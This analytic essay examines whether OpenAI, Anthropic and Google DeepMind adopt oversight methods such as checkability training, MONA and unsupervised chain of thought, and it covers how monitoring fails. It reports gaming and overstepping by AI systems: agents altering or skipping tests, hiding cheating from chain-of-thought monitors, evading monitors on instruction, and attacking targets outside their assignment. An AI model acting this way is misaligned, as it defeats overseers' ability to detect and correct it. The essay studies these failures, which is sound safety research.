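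The main documents from OpenAI are its system cards for GPT-5 (2025) and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026). Those from Anthropic are its 2023 statement *Core Views on AI Safety*, the Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card, and an engineering post about its research tool. Those from Google DeepMind are its April 2025 safety plan, the Gemini 2.5 report, and the Gemini 3 Pro model card.

| Method | Developer | Place on the adoption scale | Date of latest evidence |
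|---|---|---|---|
| Checkability training | OpenAI | Unknown | September 2026 |
| Question decomposition | Anthropic | Used in altered form, to improve performance | June 2025 |
| Reasoning faithful by construction | All three | Used in altered form, as code execution | End of 2024 |
| MONA | Google DeepMind | Paper only in January 2025, unknown since | November 2025 |

### Checkability training after the Superalignment team

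Kirchner and colleagues did their work in OpenAI's "Superalignment Games team". The team was part of Superalignment, a group OpenAI set up in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. OpenAI publicly promised the group 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. In May 2024 the group's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left within days of each other, and OpenAI disbanded the group and reassigned the remaining staff of about 25. The checkability paper came out two months later, after three of its six authors (Leike, Harri Edwards and Yuri Burda) had left the company.

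About six people familiar with the team told Fortune that it never received the promised computing power (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*). They said that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for extra chips. One said that nobody had defined how to calculate the 20%, so it could have meant 5% a year, or almost nothing until the fourth year. The sources were anonymous, and they disagreed about whether the shortage started before or after the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment, but Leike had written publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute", which supports their general account.

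Checkability training could have stalled without anyone at OpenAI deciding that 20 points of accuracy was too much to lose. The obvious next steps were to try harder problems and to separate the reasoning from the readable proof, and both needed people and computing power. The method may also have survived. The reassigned researchers could have taken it to other teams at OpenAI, and Leike could have taken it to Anthropic, which he joined before the end of May.

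OpenAI's later system cards don't settle the matter. The training sections of the GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra cards, published a year apart, open with nearly the same sentence about diverse datasets, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, keeps the same section heading. Standard text like this reveals little about what changed between models.

Elsewhere in its cards, OpenAI does name some kinds of safety training. It says it trained GPT-5 with "safe-completions", its approach at the time to teaching models not to produce disallowed content. For Astra, it describes adversarial training with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that tries to make the model follow malicious instructions. This resembles the prover–verifier game in that one model generates attacks and another learns to withstand them. But GPT-Red tries to make its target misbehave, while the sneaky prover tries to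 get a checker to accept a wrong answer, so learning to resist GPT-Red doesn't make a model's own answers easier to check.

The Astra card also contains some evidence about legibility. OpenAI used an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as a monitor to answer questions about what Astra had done. Given only actions and final answers, the monitor did better on Astra's work than on GPT-5.6 Sol's. On two of the tests, this was because Astra's final answers more often mentioned information that had influenced them, which OpenAI counts as a clear improvement in faithfulness and legibility. Given only the chain of thought, the monitor did worse on Astra's work, mainly because Astra's reasoning was shorter and often omitted the evidence the monitor needed.

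A reward for checkable answers could have produced the first result, but so could better training data or a general improvement in honesty. The evidence about the chain of thought is firmer. OpenAI is fairly confident that no significant part of Astra's training directly graded the chain of thought, and says it is still working on training schemes that encourage monitorability. It therefore seems unlikely that OpenAI applied checkability training to Astra's reasoning, though it could have applied it to the final answers.

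### The "universal verifier"

In August 2025, The Information ran an article headlined "Why 'Universal Verifiers' Are OpenAI's Secret Weapon". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely*, which summarises The Information's reporting, the universal verifier automatically rates the quality of a model's answers, even on subjective tasks such as creative writing. This reported purpose differs from that of the prover–verifier game, despite the similar name. OpenAI reportedly also used the verifier for the experimental model that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

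Alex Wei, Sheryl Hsu and Noam Brown, from the team behind that model, describe their approach in similar terms in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. They discuss using general-purpose reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to verify, instead of formal verification tools. Outcome rewards work best when a program can check the answer, and a model that grades well would extend them to essays and proofs. This gives developers a good reason to build a verifier even if they don't care whether people can follow the results.

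Checkability training requires a weak verifier. If a model writes a correct proof but skips a difficult step, a strong verifier can fill in the step and accept the proof, so the model doesn't learn to write it out. A weaker verifier that can't fill the gap gives the proof a low score, and the model learns to include the step. Kirchner and colleagues got hard-to-follow solutions when their verifier was as large as the prover. They also trained a sneaky prover, and the press accounts describe no such prover.

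The Olympiad solutions are weak evidence against the use of a legibility reward. When Wei posted them, he apologised for their "distinct style" and said the model was experimental. Three former Olympiad medallists graded each solution, so experts could evidently check the work, but checkability training is meant to let less capable readers check it.

Checkability training remains classified as "unknown" despite these reports. The category "used in altered form" requires a developer's own account, and even if the reports are accurate, the verifier they describe was used to raise performance.

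The Decoder also reports a loss of performance that OpenAI apparently did accept. The reasoning model o3 lost some of its ability when OpenAI adapted it for chat, and the public version did worse than the internal one on ARC-AGI, a difficult puzzle test. One of The Information's sources said the chat version had to be "dumbed down". If this is right, OpenAI released a weaker model than the one it had because customers needed a model they could talk to. DeepSeek's language reward also reduced performance, and both changes mainly benefited users.

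### Decomposition as a way to get better answers

Anthropic was once enthusiastic about supervising how a model works instead of what it achieves. *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023) contrasted outcome-oriented learning, in which a learner tries things until something succeeds, with process-oriented learning, in which an expert coaches the learner on method. In process-oriented learning, a model would have to justify each step before training encouraged it, so people would continue to understand the steps. Anthropic suggested that limiting training to this method might be the simplest way to avoid many of the problems with advanced AI, and might be the most promising route to safe and transparent systems up to, and somewhat beyond, human level.

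Anthropic did not train Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, on process alone. In the system card, it reported that the model sometimes wrote code that handled only the particular cases in a test instead of solving the general problem, and it traced this to reward hacking during reinforcement learning. Models learn this habit when they are rewarded for passing tests, however the code passes them. Anthropic may also have scored some steps, and it had said in *Core Views* that it wanted to study mixtures of process-based and outcome-based learning.

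The Research feature of Anthropic's Claude assistant is a clearer successor to decomposition. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, June 2025) describes how a lead agent plans an approach to the user's question and writes a task for each of several subagents. The subagents search for information in parallel, each in its own context, and report back. The lead agent combines their findings and can send out more subagents if something is missing. Finally, a separate agent matches the claims in the report to sources.

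This structure resembles factored decomposition, which Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested in 2023. In those experiments, the model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense alone. Anthropic's lead agent similarly gave instructions at first that were so short that subagents misunderstood their tasks or repeated one another's searches. Anthropic reduced these problems by having the lead agent give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries.

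Splitting up the work, which had lowered performance in 2023, now raised it. On Anthropic's internal research evaluation, a system with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents scored 90.2% better than Claude Opus 4 working alone. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The single agent failed because it searched for them one after another, while the multi-agent system divided up the list and succeeded. That task splits naturally into parts and requires more reading than a single context can handle. Radhakrishnan and colleagues' multiple-choice questions needed only a few facts, so splitting them up brought no such advantage.

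Anthropic found that a single agent typically used about four times as many tokens (the word fragments that models process) as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, so the improvement from using several agents requires nearly four times as much computing. Much of that improvement may come from the extra computing and not from the division of labour. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance, and Anthropic says that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens. It considered them a poor fit for most coding tasks, where the parts depend on one another.

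Anthropic said that separate contexts make the subagents' investigations more independent, which is related to the reason Radhakrishnan and colleagues used them. It didn't claim that the system made Claude's reasoning more faithful. If a user mentions the answer they expect, the lead agent can pass the hint on in its instructions, and the hint is still in its own context when it writes the report. Each subagent also makes many decisions, so its context is much less transparent than a single answer to "When was the band The Shins formed?"

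The citations help an overseer more than the decomposition does. A reader can open a source and see whether it supports a claim, and Anthropic's automated grader scored reports on this. Citations would help someone check the list of board members, but they don't show why the agent searched where it did or what it left out.

The research system therefore belongs under "used in altered form". It is weak evidence that Anthropic would give up accuracy for oversight, because the structure improved performance in the setting where Anthropic adopted it. It does suggest that extra computing alone was not prohibitive, since Anthropic was willing to use more of it where customers got better answers.

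### Answers that a program can check

Lyu and colleagues had a model write a program and let an interpreter compute the answer. By the end of 2024, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini could all write and run code, so a form of this method had reached hundreds of millions of people. But unlike the original, these products are not faithful by construction. The model reads the interpreter's output and then writes the reply, so the design doesn't prevent it from reporting 6 when the output is 5. The model can also answer without running any code.

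A user who can see the code can still check the calculation, which is an improvement over a number the model produced by itself. But Lyu and colleagues' results on arithmetic suggest that companies had good reason to add the feature for accuracy. The companies adopted the method in altered form, without losing accuracy on the tasks where people most often use it.

Mathematical proofs in Lean come closer to the original guarantee. AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in July 2024, searches for a proof one step at a time, and Lean checks the result. During training, AlphaProof learned from the proofs Lean accepted. It and a second system for geometry solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. Lean would have rejected a proof with a gap, so no one had to trust the model's account of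 its reasoning.

People had to translate the Olympiad problems into Lean by hand before AlphaProof could attempt them. This avoided a weakness that Kim and colleagues later found in automatic translation, where a mistranslated premise can let a worthless proof pass, but it limited the system to problems someone was willing to translate. AlphaProof took up to three days on some problems, while human contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

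A year later, Google DeepMind used an advanced version of Gemini that worked entirely in ordinary language and finished within the contestants' time limit. It solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, as did OpenAI's model. A more accurate method had replaced one whose output a program could check, and the developers went back to relying on expert graders. Once they could score higher without Lean, they had no reason to keep it for the competition. The case is weak evidence of whether they would give up accuracy for output a program can check, because the newer models were better in general and the 2025 problems were different.

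In research mathematics, unlike in most of the cases so far, the developer itself benefits directly from letting a weaker checker confirm its model's work. A new proof of a famous conjecture is worth little until other people believe it, and checking a long one by hand can take experts months. In 2026, developers released Lean versions of several proofs that their models had found. A reader of these versions needs to check only that the definitions and the final statement mean what they should, because software checks the rest.

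A Lean proof can be checked even if it is not legible or faithful. It may run to thousands of lines that no mathematician would want to read, and it need not resemble the reasoning that led the model to it. Kirchner and colleagues similarly distinguish legibility, which lets someone verify a solution, from explainability, which accounts for how the model reached it. Formal checking also requires a precise definition of success. There is no agreed formal definition of a good contract summary, or of an agent staying within its instructions, and much of the work that AI agents do lacks one too.

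### MONA and Gemini

MONA is the only one of the four methods whose inventors clearly advised against using it yet. Farquhar and colleagues present it as a method for future systems whose strategies people can't evaluate well enough. Their advice is evidence that Google DeepMind wasn't using MONA for Gemini in January 2025, so "paper only" is a reasonable classification for that date.

Google DeepMind included MONA in its longer-term plans that April, when it published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. In its announcement of the paper, the company described MONA as research that aims to keep any long-term planning by AI systems understandable to people, and said this would matter more as the technology improved. It did not commit to training any particular Gemini model with MONA.

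Later Gemini documents are too general to show whether anything changed. In the Gemini 2.5 report, published in mid-2025, Google says that it used more computing for reinforcement learning and focused on verifiable rewards and model-generated rewards. It also says that changes to the training algorithm made longer training more stable. The Gemini 3 Pro model card, from November 2025, refers to reinforcement learning that can use data on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving.

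A developer could write all of this whether or not it used MONA. A model-generated reward could be an overseer's forecast of a step's value or a score for the finished answer, and multi-step reasoning data could be used with either. Neither document includes the detail that would settle the question, which is whether a later reward reinforces earlier steps. The placement since January 2025 is therefore "unknown".

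Rohin Shah, who heads AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the MONA paper, touched on the subject indirectly in an interview with 80,000 Hours, speaking only for himself. Explaining why he doubts that training will give models ambitious long-term goals, he guessed that reinforcement learning might cover tasks of a week or a month at most. He expected a model trained this way to learn to exploit its reward within that period. MONA is meant to prevent this behaviour, so his prediction seems to assume ordinary training, in which actions are credited for later rewards. However, he was discussing what might happen by default, not how Google DeepMind trains Gemini.

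OpenAI's account of Astra describes a different response to reward hacking, the usual one of finding a hack and correcting the reward. OpenAI says that its training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions when they arise, and that it monitors all its internal reinforcement learning runs for misbehaviour.

The usual approach seems to have worked well on some tests. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking exercises and planted a forbidden shortcut nearby. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of cases. Astra never did, though it solved the assigned problem only 1.3% of the time. OpenAI cautions that the test covers only two planted services. In a separate evaluation with simulated internet access, the UK AI Security Institute found that Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't specify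 whether the internet was off limits. It did so in 2 of 500 runs when the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet.

A developer that sees hacking fall this much without changing how it credits rewards has less reason to try a method that might make its agents worse at long tasks. But the remaining failures are ones that evaluators could recognise, so the results provide little evidence about hacks that both the penalty and the test would miss.

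### How much a missing mention can show

Companies have reasons both to disclose and to withhold their use of these methods. Disclosing it would be good publicity, particularly if the method made the product slightly worse, and OpenAI's system cards show that it likes to name its safety techniques. But these methods are also training algorithms, and Shah told 80,000 Hours that some people think companies should keep algorithmic progress secret. He said that anyone who takes this argument seriously faces a trade-off over what to share, though he was fairly uncertain about the argument himself.

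Suppose the two pressures mean that a company using checkability training has a one-in-three chance of mentioning it in any given system card. If we start from a 50% chance that the company uses the method, one card with no mention lowers the estimate to 40%. Three such cards would lower it to about 23% if the decisions to mention the method were independent, but they almost certainly aren't. If the same policy governs all three cards, the second and third add no evidence, and the estimate stays at 40%. The near-identical wording of OpenAI's training sections suggests that the single-policy case is closer to the truth.

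A company's silence about a method is also stronger evidence of non-use at some companies than at others. In the same interview, Shah described Google as "paranoid" about anything it says it is doing, because it wants to be sure it is ready to continue. He finds its statements easier to trust for that reason. But this caution also means Google might use a method for some time before it was willing to say so publicly, so its silence is weaker evidence.

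An old statement of enthusiasm is not a much better guide to current practice. Shah gave the example of including alignment research in training data. Many people had favoured this two or three years earlier, hoping it would produce models that could help with the research. Opinion has since moved towards filtering it out, partly because it could teach a misaligned model how to evade safeguards. Anthropic's 2023 interest in process-oriented learning could have faded for a similar reason, or it could have continued in work the company hasn't described.

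Even if we knew that a developer doesn't use a method, we wouldn't know why. It might never have tried the method at scale, or found that training was unstable, or measured the loss of accuracy and decided it was too large. Only in the last case would the loss of accuracy have prevented adoption. DeepSeek's account of why it gave up on process reward models is unusual because it reports a failed attempt. None of the documents above contains a similar account for the four methods.

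Shah would prefer that outsiders not have to rely on a company's word, and that independent evaluators get substantial access and publish a report, probably with redactions. He was unsure whether this was politically feasible. An evaluator could learn a lot about a company's use of these methods by asking whether any part of the reward depends on a weaker model's ability to check the answer, and whether rewards for later steps reinforce earlier ones. A company could answer both questions without revealing much that would help a competitor.

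## The rule against supervising the chain of thought

When OpenAI trains a reasoning model, it scores the model's answers and actions but tries not to reward or penalise what the model writes in its chain of thought. It does this to keep the chain of thought informative enough for a monitor, usually another language model, to find signs of misbehaviour. The practice, which OpenAI describes publicly, may make its commercial models worse at their tasks.

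Unlike checkability training or MONA, leaving the chain of thought unsupervised adds nothing to training, but the developer gives up the improvement it could have gained by grading the reasoning.

### How a penalty can teach concealment

Suppose a coding agent has to fix a program so that its tests pass, and it can cheat by altering the tests. A monitor reads only the agent's chain of thought. To stop the cheating, the developer rewards the agent only if the tests pass and the monitor finds nothing wrong.

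| What the agent does | Reward for passing tests alone | Reward with the monitor added |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs the program | 1 | 1 |
| Writes that it will alter the tests, then does so | 1 | 0 |
| Alters the tests without mentioning it | 1 | 1 |

The new reward discourages open cheating, but it gives an honest repair and silent cheating the same score. If the repair is difficult, most of the rewarded attempts may be silent cheating, and training will then make it more common. The developer also loses the warning that open cheating gave.

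OpenAI tested this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025). The team first checked whether the chain of thought was worth protecting. They used GPT-4o, a weaker model, to monitor a frontier model from the same family as o1 and o3-mini while it was training on coding tasks.

During that run, the agent found two tricks that worked in nearly every task. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made the testing software skip them. Both left recognisable text in the code, so the team could count how many cases the monitor caught.

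| What the monitor read | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Actions, outputs and chain of thought | 93% | 97% | 95% |

The monitor that read the reasoning missed 5% of cases, compared with 40% for the monitor that saw only actions. The share of its flags that matched one of the two tricks was only slightly lower, at 77% compared with 81%. Some of its other flags were probably correct too, because it was looking for any kind of misbehaviour.

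The team then tested the penalty on a less advanced agent. They trained it on similar tasks and told it not to alter the tests, but left it able to do so. An attempt counted as cheating if it passed every test but failed at least one after the team undid the agent's changes to the tests. Under the ordinary reward, the agent cheated more and more as training went on. It also wrote openly about cheating, and by halfway through training, a monitor that saw only its chain of thought caught almost every case.

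With the penalty, the agent cheated less and produced more honest solutions than the ordinary agent throughout training. But it still cheated at a substantial rate, and the monitor now caught almost none of it. Baker and colleagues call this obfuscated reward hacking. A developer without the team's independent count of cheating would have seen better results and almost no sign of cheating in the reasoning, and might have concluded that the problem was solved. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), says that the penalty leaves most of the misbehaviour in place and makes models hide their intent.

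Concealment was fairly easy in the experiment because the monitor could not see the agent's actions and the cheating was simple enough to do without written planning. Baker and colleagues think complicated hacks would be harder to hide for now, but they expect this protection to weaken as models become able to do more without written reasoning.

### What a developer gives up

The team compared the two agents after discarding any attempts the monitor flagged. Early in training, the penalised agent solved more problems honestly than the ordinary agent and cheated no more often. About a quarter of the way through, the penalised agent's rate of cheating rose quickly while the ordinary agent's stayed low.

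A developer able to see that turning point could stop there and keep a more capable model that was just as safe. The team could see it because they had built tasks in which a program could detect the cheating. Most real tasks have no such check, so a developer following the rule gives up the gain because it can't tell when the model starts to conceal its cheating.

Filtering finished attempts also has a cost. The team let each agent try a task up to 32 times, stopping when the monitor accepted a solution. Midway through training, the monitor often rejected all 32 of the ordinary agent's attempts. The filter was working as intended, but a customer would have paid for 32 attempts without getting a solution.

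The rule also restricts other things a developer might want to do with the reasoning:

- **Show it to users.** A model may write out dangerous chemical information before deciding to refuse a request. Training the reasoning to comply with content policies would put it under the pressure the rule is meant to avoid. Baker and colleagues suggest having a separate model write a summary for users.
- **Make it shorter.** A penalty for length saves computing, but it leaves the monitor less to read and may push more of the reasoning into the network's internal calculations.
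- **Make it more readable.** DeepSeek's language reward, process supervision and checkability training all break the rule if a developer applies them to the chain of thought.

The last restriction conflicts with some of the other oversight methods. Researchers had generally regarded process supervision as safer than rewarding outcomes. Baker and colleagues argue that it can make reasoning less informative and recommend keeping some training on outcomes alone. They leave open whether a developer could safely supervise part of the chain, or train for legibility with something like the prover–verifier game.

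No developer has published how much accuracy a released model loses because of the rule. The loss could be very small, since DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved greatly at mathematics without any guidance on how to reason. OpenAI's rule therefore shows that a company will give up some improvement for oversight, but not that it would accept a loss as large as the 20-point legibility tax.

### Two meanings of "monitorability tax"

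Baker and colleagues use "monitorability tax" mainly to mean accepting a weaker model by not training against the monitor, though they also mention the extra computing needed to run the finished model.

Nine months later, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) applied the term to a choice between models. A larger network does more calculation for each token it writes, so it has more opportunity to reason without writing the reasoning down. OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of 100 and gave them all reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. It then ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared how easy the models were to monitor at equal performance.

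In general, a smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger model that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. The price was more computing. Some invented figures show how the trade works:

| Choice | Computing per task | Tasks solved | Ease of monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, brief reasoning | 1 unit | 70% | Low |
| Small model, long reasoning | 3 units | 70% | High |
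| Large model, longer reasoning | 3 units | 74% | Medium |

A developer satisfied with 70% uses two extra units of computing to make monitoring easier. A developer that would have used three units anyway loses four percentage points. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for both comparisons and describes the capability loss in the second as small.

This result is less certain than a measured loss of accuracy would be. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the results for one mid-sized model differed noticeably from the pattern in the rest. The performance tests covered mathematics, science and coding, the same subjects used in training, so the trade-off could be different on unfamiliar work. The comparison also ignored waiting time, and a small model that reasons for three times as long may be too slow for some customers.

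The tax described in the March paper applies once, during training, while the one in the December paper applies every time someone uses the model. A developer can accept either without the other. OpenAI said in December that accepting the second might become necessary as models improved and people used them for higher-stakes work, which suggests it was not yet doing so routinely.

### From o1-preview to published tests

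The rule goes back to OpenAI's first reasoning product, o1-preview, which it released in September 2024. Users saw only a summary of the model's reasoning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the company hid the full chain of thought to protect it in the long term from pressure to supervise it. He says OpenAI has tried to keep to the rule ever since.

He says a secondary reason for hiding the reasoning was to stop competitors from training their own models on it, though he insists that monitorability was the bigger priority. The hidden reasoning in o1-preview is therefore weaker evidence of sacrifice than the training rule, because hiding the text had a commercial benefit, while leaving it ungraded has no obvious benefit beyond saving effort.

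In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published a joint position paper arguing that monitoring the chain of thought is valuable and that the industry should work together to preserve it. The paper showed that the idea had support at competing companies, but not that each company had a rule against grading the reasoning or kept to it.

The December study gave OpenAI a way to track whether the protection was working. In each of its 13 evaluations, a monitor tries to work out something about a model's behaviour, such as whether a hint changed the model's answer, which theorem it used, or whether it cheated on a coding task. The score combines the share of real cases the monitor catches with the share of innocent ones it clears, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero. Monitors that read the chain of thought did far better than those that read only actions and answers.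 In two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose at first and then stayed roughly level.

These tests deliberately do not require complete faithfulness. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that leaves the step 2 × 2 = 4 out of its reasoning during a long multiplication. A monitor that can fill in that step can still follow the calculation.

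In their April 2026 post, they released most of the test data and promised that OpenAI would report monitorability in the system cards of future frontier reasoning models. OpenAI also added results to the cards of four earlier models. The promise holds only as long as monitoring the chain of thought remains an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy, but it makes a decline in monitorability much easier to notice.

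Guan and colleagues also state the rule more carefully than Pachocki does. OpenAI aims to avoid "strong optimization pressure directly" on chains of thought, which allows weak or indirect pressure. Some indirect pressure is hard to avoid. The same network produces both the reasoning and the answer, so training the answer to sound a certain way can change the reasoning too. Fixing the loopholes that a monitor detects also applies indirect pressure, because it leaves only the hacks that the monitor missed.

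### Accidental grading at OpenAI and Anthropic

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have graded chains of thought by mistake. In 2026, OpenAI built a system to detect such errors and ran it on its past training. OpenAI found that some graders, the models that score attempts during reinforcement learning, had been able to read the reasoning. These graders had scored 1.5% of the attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI showed a draft of the finding to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, before publishing it. Redwood responded with *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

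OpenAI concluded that the error had probably done little damage. The graders' access to the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on their scores, and monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected stages. OpenAI also repeated the training of another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on its monitorability score, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood Research mostly agreed, and estimated that this evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the error would otherwise have caused. Its remaining doubt was about rare statements. If a model mentioned wanting power in one of every 1,000 affected attempts, and the grader penalized it each time, this would involve only about 15 of every million attempts in the whole run (the review's figure is ten times too high). A general monitorability score could easily miss that, yet a very large training run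 might still teach the model to stop mentioning the subject. Redwood put the chance that the model had learned to suppress something like this at roughly 3%.

OpenAI's follow-up experiments suggest that so little exposure usually changes nothing, but they tested other properties of the reasoning. The effect also depends on how much reinforcement learning OpenAI did, which the company keeps secret for commercial reasons. Redwood Research thought the published evidence would not convince anyone who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively.

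Anthropic's errors affected a larger share of training. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical fault exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function in training Claude Mythos. The same fault affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate, smaller fault had already affected Opus 4.6, and a miscommunication had exposed chains of thought to the reward function in training Opus 4. Anthropic disclosed these incidents itself.

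On the adoption scale, OpenAI's rule belongs under "used and later weakened". Lapses weakened the rule, but the detection system suggests that the company still wants to follow it. Anthropic's position is less clear, because much of the evidence that it wanted to keep reasoning away from the reward comes from its admissions that it failed to do so. Google DeepMind's position is unknown, since its researchers' support for the position paper is weak evidence of how the company trains Gemini.

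Companies that decided to keep graders away from the chain of thought also had to check that the rule was being followed. They train with many graders and many kinds of task, and a single misconfigured grader can break the rule for months without anyone noticing. The detection systems and audits needed to catch such errors add a little development work, on top of any accuracy lost by following the rule.

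### GPT-6 Astra becomes harder to monitor

OpenAI still described models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor in its research on whether models can control their chains of thought. That assessment changed with the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, because its shorter chains of thought gave a monitor substantially less information than GPT-5.6 Sol's had.

OpenAI found that the gap narrows when Astra writes more, but in two of the tests Astra remained harder to monitor even when its reasoning was as long as Sol's. In one of them, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers to health questions, while its chain of thought gave reasons that appeared unrelated to that opinion. Monitors that could read everything, which is how OpenAI monitors Astra in use, also did worse with Astra than with Sol at most lengths.

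OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, both looked at abilities that could make monitoring less reliable:

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Followed instructions about the form of its reasoning (OpenAI, reasoning of 750–1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Followed such instructions (UK institute's test) | 48% | 93% |
| Length of competition mathematics problem solved half the time without written reasoning, in human working time | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

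The instructions in OpenAI's test were harmless, such as writing only in lowercase. The test matters because a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to shape it for a monitor. The mathematics result matters more directly, since a monitor can't read reasoning that a model never writes. The institute warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate that figure. In tests where OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection, it escaped some monitors more often than Sol did.

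OpenAI released the model anyway. It judged that Astra was better behaved than Sol overall, and it treats a model's alignment as the main protection, with monitoring as an additional layer. Its decision to ship a more capable model that was harder to oversee is evidence that it does not put monitorability above all other goals.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company added monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all customers' use of Astra with tools, at "significant compute cost". The monitoring doesn't lower the model's accuracy, and it is a different expense from running a smaller model for longer, but it is still one of the clearer cases of a developer spending money on oversight in a released product.

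### Recurrent depth and the alleged red line

A few days before the release, The Information reported that OpenAI had used a technique called recurrent depth in Astra. In an ordinary language model, each token passes through a stack of layers once before the model writes the next token. With recurrent depth, also called a looped Transformer, the data passes through some of the layers several times. A 60-layer model that runs 20 of its layers three times does 100 layers' worth of calculation in sequence before it writes each token.

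Looped models can save a great deal of money. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, cites studies in which they matched standard models with 50% to 90% less computing. Looping is a danger to oversight because the extra passes leave no text. With enough of them, a model could do most of its reasoning internally and write down only the answer.

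Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that if the report was true, the company "seems to be violating one of the few redlines" in the industry. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that the move was potentially reckless. He pointed out that investigators had relied on chains of thought to work out why OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July. Others worried less about Astra itself than that competitors might copy the technique and take it much further.

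Pachocki replied within hours that the depth of calculation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, Astra is far from a model that does all its reasoning without writing it out. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka argued that reusing layers does not by itself suppress written reasoning, and that a larger ordinary model would also do more calculation before each token. Some critics softened their view after Pachocki's statement. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, was not too worried about doubling GPT-4's effective depth, but he worried that it could lead gradually to many more loops.

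The charge confuses the rule against grading the chain of thought with a separate norm that discourages designs that move reasoning out of text. Nobody has shown that OpenAI deliberately broke the first rule with Astra. According to reporting quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026), the 2025 position paper cited research describing this kind of hidden reasoning. OpenAI had moved in a direction that the paper had warned about, but the companies had never agreed on a limit, and in September 2026 OpenAI employees were among those calling for one.

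OpenAI researchers said they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. If so, the company gave up some efficiency, which is a monitorability tax in the sense of the March 2025 paper. Outsiders can't tell how large the tax was, because the useful number of loops might have been small anyway for ordinary engineering reasons.

### Disagreement over the cause

In its system card, OpenAI denies that architecture or direct training pressure explains Astra's greater control over its reasoning. Tomek Korbak, a researcher at the company, extended the denial to the overall fall in monitorability, which he attributed to a jump in intelligence. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, Astra's sparser reasoning was unintentional.

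Pachocki gives three causes:

- Models now mix reasoning with using tools and communicating with people and other AI systems. OpenAI has to supervise many of those interactions, which blurs the boundary around the reasoning it leaves alone.
- Models have become better at reasoning about, and manipulating, their own reasoning.
- Better pretraining lets them do more without writing any reasoning at all.

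The first of these is a significant concession, because training the messages an agent sends between periods of reasoning may shape the reasoning itself, even if no grader reads the chain of thought. This pressure will probably grow as agents do more of their work in teams.

Mowshowitz, an independent writer on AI, doubts that greater capability fully explains the fall. He would have expected a model with Astra's general abilities to solve problems of about five to nine minutes without written reasoning, well short of 30 minutes. He also notes that earlier OpenAI research had found that reinforcement learning reduces a model's control over its chain of thought, while Astra's control increased during training. He suggests that something else changed, perhaps the looping itself or unnoticed pressure on the reasoning.

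OpenAI's main supporting evidence is that a model's control over its chain of thought rises with its ability to work without one. That correlation can't rule out recurrent depth as an explanation, because extra passes through the network should improve that ability. A more direct test would be to train two models that differ only in whether they have the loops, and compare how easy they are to monitor. OpenAI may have done this internally, but it has published only its conclusion.

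Later evidence points to a broad trend rather than something peculiar to Astra. In November 2026, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that models' ability to reason without writing out the steps closely follows improvements in pretraining. This fits Pachocki's third cause, although a change in architecture can itself improve pretraining. In December, the UK AI Security Institute reported a similar trend across frontier models, which increasingly solved hard problems with no visible reasoning and had more control over what their reasoning showed.

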